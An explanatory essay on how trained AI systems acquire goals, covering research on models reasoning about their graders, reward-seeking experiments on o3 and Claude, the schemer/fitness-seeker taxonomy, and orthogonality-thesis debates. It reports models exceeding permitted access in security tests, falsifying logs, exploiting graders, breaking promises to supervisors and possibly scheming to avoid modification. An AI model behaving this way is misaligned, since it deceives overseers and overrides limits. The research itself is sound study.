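Later incidents suggest that a task in the prompt can still override trained principles. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run without the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and a similar one in British government testing partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow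 task. Yet Kutasov and colleagues had written in May that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

Giving a model a goal in words therefore provides access and report, because the model can judge outcomes against the text and repeat it. It does not by itself create an internal state that guides action. When the goal is in a prompt, an operator can look for evidence of such a state by changing the goal and seeing whether the model's actions change, as with the value of staples in the workshop. A principle stored in the weights is harder to test, because editing a sentence of the constitution after training does not change the model. Researchers can instead train copies of a model on conflicting documents and compare how the copies act, but the tests must be very different from the documents.

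## Models that form beliefs about how they are graded

Even if the reward function is a black box to the training algorithm, a pretrained language model can guess how its work will be scored, because its training text covers exams, software testing and reinforcement learning. The task often provides more clues. For example, a folder of unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) suggests that the score depends on passing them.

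Suppose a model has to write a function that averages a list of numbers, but the task doesn't specify what to do with an empty list. The hidden tests might require either 0 or an error. A learner with no other information would guess right half the time. If 80% of similar tests in the model's pretraining text require an error, and the hidden tests are typical, a model that chooses the error will be right about 80% of the time on its first attempt. It hasn't seen the rule, but unlike the searcher in the no-free-lunch theorem, it has a useful hypothesis about it.

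Training can also make this kind of guessing more common. When a response earns a reward, the update makes the model more likely to repeat any thoughts about the tests that it wrote before its answer. If responses with such thoughts earn more reward on average, the thoughts will become more common, even if the algorithm has no information about what they mean.

### Reasoning about grading in o3

Researchers have seen o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, form beliefs about how it is graded. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's training in skills such as coding, before it had any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in its prompt.

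Another model read o3's written reasoning and flagged metagaming. Metagaming became more common during training, both on tests of ability and on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Explicit statements that the task was an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on those evaluations, even though o3 had not trained on them. Such statements stayed at zero on tests of ability.

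Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning hardly changed in length. Incentives did matter. In one quiz, reasoning about being evaluated increased over training when the prompt said that a high score would stop the model's deployment, but not when it said that a low score would.

The effects of safety training then varied widely across tests. The table compares the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from this stage of training with the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

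| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Quiz where a high score stops deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row meant that the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

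The model's guesses about its situation were sometimes wrong. One question asked whether the question itself was part of how developers oversee the model, and the late checkpoint answered incorrectly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation as the source. A model can also recognise an alignment evaluation and wrongly conclude that the evaluators reward obedience to every instruction. Before safety training, o3 acted badly in 95.2% of runs of the log test, so if it was trying to please the evaluators, it had usually misjudged what they wanted.

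Metagaming doesn't give a network access to its reward function. The network only has an estimate of how it is graded, which can be wrong like any of its other beliefs.

### Choosing between an instruction and a reward

A model can reason about a grader without changing what it does. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of whether such reasoning affects behavior. A user asks for an odd or an even number, and a stray block of text in the prompt indicates that the opposite kind will earn a reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed this hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model did.

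The model seems to have responded to the number's label, not to just any conspicuous number in the prompt. It ignored the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", and over training it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". The late checkpoint followed a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which it had to decode in its reasoning. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt explained that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted.

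The prompt in this test states the reward, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A capable model may also suspect that it is being tested and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 did this in a similar experiment, where it treated the stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

### Training two copies on opposite documents

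Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore put the information into the model's weights instead of its prompt. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal this, because a model that does what the developers want acts the same as one that does what the grader rewards whenever the two agree. CoinRun had the same problem, since the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

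The experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a harmless feature of Python code with two alternatives. For example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
2. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops.
3. A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the authorities prefer and never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate an example.
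4. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. The first term is the rate of $f$ in the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers the alternative. The second term is the rate of $f$ in the copy trained to believe the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority equally strongly would have a gap of −70, and a model that ignored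 both would have a gap of 0.

A percentage can't rise much when it is already close to 100, so the researchers also compare log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. In the example, the log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, a gap of 3.58.

The documents include a second authority because early experiments, which described only one authority's preference at a time, had a problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model that served its users might follow that preference because it assumed users shared it.

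This is the same kind of test as changing the value of staples in the workshop, except that the researchers change a belief about the grader instead of the goal. The beliefs are also false, so a large gap shows that an internal state about the grader guides the model's actions, whether or not the model knows anything true about its reward.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each model sided most with the authority it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training that did not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That model was gpt-oss-120b.

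They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in their tests. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for its version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the Kimi model absorbed its training less. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than those exploits.

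The researchers then measured four checkpoints of o3, again from before its safety training, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's advantage over each of its three opponents (users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. On coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, however, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

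The pattern was similar for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by using it. The researchers trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

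| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could therefore be more honest than the early one or far less honest, depending on what it believed the grader would reward. A good score on an honesty test would be weak evidence of how such a model behaves when it believes the grader rewards something else.

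The gap could have grown for other reasons. The documents' claims appeared more often in later checkpoints' reasoning, which might have strengthened the beliefs' effect. When the researchers kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew, but this filter removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's responses on many tasks. A grader may also seem more relevant to programming than a company's leadership. To check this, Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so. The trend comes from a single training run, so other models may differ.

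A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model doesn't seek reward, that the documents failed to change its beliefs, or that the task didn't bring those beliefs to mind. The method also can't establish why a model follows its grader, because different motives would produce the same gap. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval because that protects some other goal, for example by making developers less likely to change the model.

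### Grader awareness inside Claude

A model may act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. A model's internal activity can provide evidence missing from its written reasoning. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that a monitor reading this activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that this result concerns awareness and doesn't directly measure reward-seeking.

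The rate was higher in Claude Fable 5, at least in the coding environments whose graders were easiest to exploit. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card reports that the model had unspoken awareness of the grader in about 24% of training episodes and was trying to exploit the grader in 6%. Anthropic (2026) found the awareness mainly with a tool that translates internal activity into words, and linear probes supported the result. Most of this awareness seemed to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work.

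Anthropic also suppressed the internal pattern for grader awareness while the model worked. Some behaviours that graders encourage became rarer, and the model earned less reward. Changing the awareness therefore changes what the model does, which was not true of most of the values Luo and colleagues read from language models. The effects were mostly superficial, however, and concerned habits of style and presentation. Misaligned behaviour did not seriously increase, though it might have if the model had been behaving well only because it expected a grade.

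### Several motivations fit the same rewards

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general account of which motivations training favours. It treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the network's actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to a certain result.

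Suppose a model earns one point for each of ten tests that its program passes, and one of the tests is faulty and expects a wrong result. A correct program passes nine. A program that also gives the wrong result expected by the faulty test passes all ten. Three models with very different motivations would submit the second program:

- The first wants reward.
- The second wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It expects to have more influence over this if training preserves its goal and developers deploy it, so it seeks reward as a means.
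- The third has a patchwork of narrower motivations, one of which is to make every test pass.

Each of the three models earns ten points, so the reward can't distinguish them. A model that wanted only to write correct programs, as the developers intended, would earn nine, so a flawed reward can favour all three over it. Mallen and Shlegeris call the second model a schemer and the third a kludge. The first belongs to a group they call fitness-seekers, which want reward or something closely tied to being selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes two more, one that wants each individual action reinforced and one that wants to be deployed regardless of its reward.

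These models could behave very differently after training. A reward-seeker would probably keep doing whatever it thought a grader would reward. The model that wants paperclips would have reason to seek power once deployed. The third model's behaviour would depend on the details of its patchwork.

To predict which motivation a network will have, Mallen and Shlegeris combine these selection pressures with implicit priors, their term for everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others. These priors favour different motivations. A single general motivation may take fewer weights to store than a patchwork of motivations. Far more long-term goals than reward-like goals would lead a model to seek reward, which favours schemers. But a schemer, unlike a reward-seeker, has to work out why reward serves its goal. Pretraining and how prominently developers present the motivation they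 intend also affect which motivations are likely.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their account may fail if early events in training have lasting effects. A model that is penalized a few times for some exploit may never try it again, even if a subtler version would get more reward. They also don't expect training to produce models that get the maximum reward. Many current models probably finish training without discovering exploits that would have increased their reward.

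Readers raised further objections. Oliver Habryka thought that reflection, which the account leaves out, would be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. Another reader objected that counting possible goals shows nothing without an argument about which goals neural networks tend to learn. A third pointed out that developers now shape motivations directly with text, such as a constitution, and doubted that this fits a theory about selection by reward. The reply was that the theory covers any process that selects patterns by their behaviour, including one in which a model generates its own training examples. This breadth makes the theory harder to test.

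Mallen and Shlegeris note that the definition of a motivation is broad enough to cover any behaviour, because a model can count as seeking whatever action it takes in each situation. They present motivations as a way to predict behaviour and make no claim about mechanisms inside the network.

The results for o3 are evidence against a patchwork that involves no beliefs about the grader, at least on the tasks where the gap was large. They don't distinguish a model that wants reward for itself from one that seeks it as a means to another goal. Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about whether its experiment could distinguish the two. One argued that a model with long-term plans would not reveal itself by following such an obvious hint, so the late checkpoint probably wanted reward for itself. The reply there was that the checkpoint had not yet been trained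 to appear well behaved, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from the choice. A model that first sought reward as a means might also come to seek it out of habit, without thinking about its original goal.

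## What this means for the orthogonality thesis

A network trained by reward usually has no separate goal function that someone could replace. Beren Millidge argued from this in 2023 that AI systems that can switch between arbitrary goals require a lot of computation, so people should not expect them by default.

### Millidge's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Planning every decision afresh takes a great deal of computation, so developers train amortised policies instead.
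2. An amortised policy is tied to one reward. It may do very badly under a different reward function, and it may never have learned facts about the world that its own reward made irrelevant.
3. An agent that is ready for any goal has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need, and it can't use shortcuts that work for only one goal.
4. This trade-off is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Specialising in a few tasks is cheap, while full generality is prohibitively expensive.

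Millidge concludes that completely separating goals from intelligence is one end of a range, and that both people and neural networks fall short of it. How steeply the required resources rise as the separation increases could determine whether the future contains one very general AI, several, or many specialised ones.

The first two steps describe a tendency, with exceptions such as the Sokoban network, which learned to plan. The mail robot illustrates the third step. If every junction has four exits, a direction takes 2 bits, so storing the direction to the post room from each of the 100 junctions takes 200 bits. A map has to record which junction each exit leads to. Naming one of 100 junctions takes 7 bits, so the map takes 100 × 4 × 7 = 2,800 bits, 14 times as much. But separate directions to every junction would take about 20,000 bits. The map takes less memory once the robot has more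 than 14 destinations, though the robot has to search it before each trip.

Generality requires extra resources here, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't explain why, because the robot always knows where it has to go. The theorem counts only the candidates that a search tests, so it leaves out memory and computing time, the resources in Millidge's third step. Where the theorem does apply, all methods perform equally well, so it would make generality impossible with any amount of resources. The fourth step therefore fails, but the conclusion could still hold. The results on reward-free exploration support it better, because they quantify the resources needed to prepare for every goal.

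Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, found another part of the price. They proved that an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. Their agent receives its goal as an input. On any goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

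$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of up to 501.

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the workshop controller must commit in advance to one of two results from ten runs of machine A. A competent controller prefers "at least seven trays of paperclips", which has a 65% chance of success, to "at most six". It also prefers "at most seven" to "at least eight", which has only a 38% chance. Its preference switches at seven trays out of ten, which shows that the machine makes paperclips about 70% of the time.

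Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need this knowledge. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment. These theorems support Millidge's claim that flexibility requires extra knowledge. But the theorems concern what an observer could extract from a policy, so they don't show that the agent keeps its world model or its goal in a separate component.

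### Agents that accept any goal

Liron Shapira, who writes about AI risk, expects one general AI system to replace many specialised ones despite its cost. Shapira calls an AI goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and effectively steer the future towards it, by analogy with Turing-completeness, the ability of a computer to run any program. Shapira expects AI to develop as computer hardware did. In the 1970s, an arcade game such as Breakout had circuits that could play only that game, but today even a toothbrush or a microwave oven contains a general-purpose chip with software for its particular job.

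One critic objected that a program acting at random will eventually reach any goal within its power, so the definition depends on how fast an agent must be to count as effective. If the possible goals include every arrangement of the atoms in the universe, no agent is faster on average than random action. Shapira replied that the same criticism applies to computers. Most possible outputs are too long for any real computer to print, yet Turing-completeness is still a useful idea.

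This is a fair reply, but it makes goal-completeness a matter of degree, which is what Millidge's argument is about. General-purpose chips are slower than chips designed for one task, so Bitcoin miners still use specialized chips. General-purpose chips took over most other work because being slower stopped mattering. Language models that take their goals from a prompt suggest that something similar is happening in AI. An engineer who discussed the idea with Shapira still expected companies to choose narrow systems wherever a failure would be dangerous, much as product designers prefer a simple microcontroller to a full computer when the microcontroller is enough.

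### What arguments about risk need

Millidge acknowledges that the argument is only about orthogonality at runtime. Several readers replied that the orthogonality thesis has always been about design. It requires only that, for each goal, some capable agent could exist.

Critics answer that this defence makes the thesis too weak to support forecasts about AI, because showing that an agent is possible doesn't show that developers are likely to build it. The name adds to the confusion between what is possible and what is likely, since statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is possible.

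*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* combines the orthogonality thesis with the idea that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. It concludes that, before a capable agent is deployed, nobody should be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This argument only has to assume that training a capable system doesn't guarantee a safe goal. Anyone who claims that disaster is likely has to show more, and usually relies on a view about how easily training instils different goals or which goals it tends to produce.

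### Whether capable agents with almost any goal can exist

Black-box training makes no difference to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal. Even if training by reward never produced an agent with a particular goal, another method might, and Armstrong's argument that such agents can exist doesn't depend on how anyone builds them.

The main challenge to the orthogonality thesis comes from moral philosophy. Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Some moral realists think that a fully rational person would see that this indifference makes no sense, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Others reply that intelligence in Bostrom's sense is skill at prediction and planning. Such skill can make an agent's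 views more coherent, but an agent that starts with strange enough values may become perfectly coherent without reaching the right ones. This disagreement does not depend on whether an agent's goals come from training or are written by hand.

### Whether any goal is equally easy to train in

In the strong form of the thesis that Arbital describes, a goal makes an agent harder to design only if the goal is hard to achieve. Training by reward adds another difficulty, which depends on how often the untrained system earns the reward by chance.

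Suppose a network runs a greenhouse and chooses one of four settings each day. One developer gives it a daily reward that is higher the closer the temperature is to 20 degrees. Every choice gets an informative score, so training can improve the network from the start. Another developer rewards it only when an orchid flowers, which takes ten correct settings in a row. A network that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, the same odds as hitting the 20-bit target, and it learns nothing until then. An explicit-goal agent that understood orchids could work out the ten settings without any trials.

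Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, created a similar situation with a language model of 1.5 billion weights. They gave the model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten paths of ten points each leading out from the centre, and asked it to write out the path to a given end point. The model never found a correct path, so it learned nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning.

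Three more elaborate methods also failed. Two of them judge each step of the model's reasoning by whether attempts that continue from that step succeed, which provides no information when every attempt fails. For one of these methods, the researchers then used stronger models, which could often solve the problem, to judge the steps. The judgments varied from step to step, but the model learned to repeat characters or words instead of finding paths.

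A much simpler change, drawing half of the training problems from an easier version with five paths of five points, taught the model to solve the hard version as well. A copy trained only on the easier problems solved about 65% of the hard ones. A model of this size can therefore do the task, and the original training failed because the model never earned a reward to learn from.

Only some kinds of easier problems helped the model with the hard version. Stars with only two paths didn't help, because the model learned to check two paths and then answer. Paths of only two points didn't help either, because it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack.

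*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes the same obstacle in programming. A model with 4 billion weights learned nothing when it was rewarded only for passing every test, because none of its programs passed them all. It began to learn when it was rewarded for the share of tests passed. Fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test for a while, until the model suddenly discovered the key strategy. It went on to solve nearly all the problems when allowed several attempts at each.

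Intermediate rewards make it easier to train a network to pursue a goal, but they can also change the goal it learns. If the greenhouse developer adds a reward for every new bud, the network may learn to produce as many buds as possible, whether or not they open. So developers may have to choose between a reward that expresses their goal exactly and one the network can learn from.

Some goals are harder to train than others when reward is the only training signal. Bostrom expected an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, to be easier to create than one with human values. The orchid goal is also simple, but its simplicity doesn't help the network find its first reward.

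The differences are smaller when developers can put a goal into words. A language model that has read about orchids may need only an instruction to pursue a goal involving them. Such models are still probably best at goals that people might plausibly have, because they learned from people's writing. One of Millidge's readers suggested that later training changes which goals are easiest to instill. On this view, a network trained to chat should be easier to align with friendly aims than with power-seeking, and the reverse should hold for a network trained on long strategic games. If so, alignment could become harder as developers train models on longer tasks.

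### Whether current training produces arbitrary goals

Joe Carlsmith used the number of possible goals to argue that a trained model might scheme, meaning that it would behave well in training in order to gain power later. A great many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, while a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith concluded that scheming deserves substantial probability unless we know something that makes the non-scheming outcome more likely.

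In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same counting argument would predict that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the others wrong, so the counting argument predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but it learned to add. Training therefore doesn't pick evenly from all the functions that fit the data, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to think that it picks evenly from goals.

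They also reject the idea of a goal slot, a component whose contents someone could replace without changing how the rest of the agent works. They quote Millidge on the drawbacks of such flexibility and add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. In their view, which they call goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that suit particular situations, and people talk about its goal to summarise those habits.

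Even an explicit objective inside a system may describe its behaviour badly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough candidates, they think, the system would choose plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than plot to stop patients from suing.

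Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Learning that he once chose golf, when the town had many more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't alter that estimate much. Carlsmith agrees that real evidence about Bob's tastes, or about which goals training favours, would quickly outweigh the count.

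Carlsmith also thinks that explicit goals explain some behaviour, such as when a person buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and know the ticket will get them there. Another critic pointed out that evolution shaped whole organisms rather than assembling them from parts, yet still produced very modular bodies. Evidence from the Sokoban network supports each side on a different point. Changing the network's stored plans changed its route, so those plans are more than an observer's summary of its habits, but researchers found no goal slot in it.

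*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment in support of reductionism. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier failed, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because many sets of weights can compute the same function. The Sokoban researchers found plans by looking at the network's activity instead of its weights.

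Black-box training supports a narrower conclusion than Carlsmith's counting argument. Several goals can earn the same reward, so developers can't be sure that a network has learned the one they intended. But the alternatives are closely related to what happened in training. In CoinRun, for example, the agent learned to go right because the coin had always been there during training. Nothing in that training would have led it to value staples. We should therefore expect some unintended goals, but not goals picked at random from everything an agent could want.

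Belrose and Pope consider this kind of ambiguity harmless because, they argue, training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. A frog that snaps at small black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, as long as the dots are flies. The CoinRun agent behaved well until researchers moved the coin. Language models constantly meet new situations, so developers can't count on training to have covered the ones that matter.

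Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Matthew Barnett, who agrees that the counting argument is weak, thinks this is far too confident. Developers might reward scheming by mistake, for instance, and rebutting the counting argument doesn't rule that out. The o3 results make this worry more concrete because they show that training can strengthen a model's tendency to act on beliefs about its grader.

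Training can also change a model's goals unintentionally. Owain Evans, director of the research organisation TruthfulAI, discusses one example, emergent misalignment, in an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026). Training a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. If the model's goals and skills were in separate components, developers could presumably teach it a bad habit without affecting the rest of its character.

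### Whether goals stay the same as intelligence grows

*The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are unaffected by it. The relationship between values and intelligence would be orthogonal if they were independent, and diagonal if all agents came to share the same values as they became more intelligent. An oblique relationship lies between the two, so greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. Taylor's very rough guess is that the true angle is only three degrees from the diagonal.

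Taylor argues that people express goals in terms of what they think exists. As an agent learns more physics, it may stop dividing the world into things like paperclips and then have to decide what its old goal means in the new terms. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing this. But the problem doesn't always arise in practice, since people who want a table usually still want one after learning that it is made of atoms.

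Another argument is that an observer can exchange beliefs for values without changing an agent's behaviour. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 20%. She values a wet day at 5 with an umbrella and 0 without, and a dry day at 9 with an umbrella and 10 without. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 to her, and leaving it is worth 8, so she takes it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 50%, but cares only 0.4 times as much as Ann about what happens on wet days and 1.6 times as much about dry ones. His values also come to 8.2 and 8. The general rule is

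$$P'(w)\,U'(w,a)=P(w)\,U(w,a)$$

where $P$ and $U$ are Ann's probability and value for each state of the world $w$ and action $a$, and $P'$ and $U'$ are Ben's. Taylor reasons that if beliefs depend on intelligence, and nobody can separate them from values by watching what an agent does, values probably depend on intelligence too.

This doesn't follow. If Ann and Ben hear the same weather forecast and update correctly, the forecast multiplies both sides of the equation by the same factor, so they still make the same choices as each other. Both can become better informed without changing their values. The example shows that behaviour leaves the line between beliefs and values unclear, as Armstrong and Mindermann also found, but it doesn't show that learning moves that line. Taylor regards this as one of the weaker arguments.

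The Sokoban network better illustrates obliqueness. Its preference for short routes is a by-product of how it searches, so replacing the search with a better one could change the preference, even if nobody intended that.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, goes further than Taylor. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that training, self-modification and competition would not plausibly produce one. An agent devoted to paperclips would have to keep translating that idea into its changing picture of the world and resist changes to itself that made it more adaptable. On this argument, rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would have to do neither, so they would probably win in the long run.

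The disadvantages might be small, however. An agent that wants paperclips also has good reason to become more intelligent, and could put off making any until it had no rivals left. According to the essay, such an agent might need to win only once, but would still need a great deal of intelligence to hold on to power. A reader added that ants are extremely successful without being very clever, so competition may not favour intelligence as strongly as the essay assumes. The essay's argument also depends on competition among agents, whereas developers currently decide which models to train further and which to release. The essay lists findings that would count against its argument, including capable models that keep their exact training targets through large changes in how they understand the world.

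Neither Taylor nor the essay predicts that more intelligent machines will automatically be good for people. Wei Dai replied to Taylor that alignment matters as much as ever, as long as superintelligent systems can end up with different values and people could accept only some of those values as their own.
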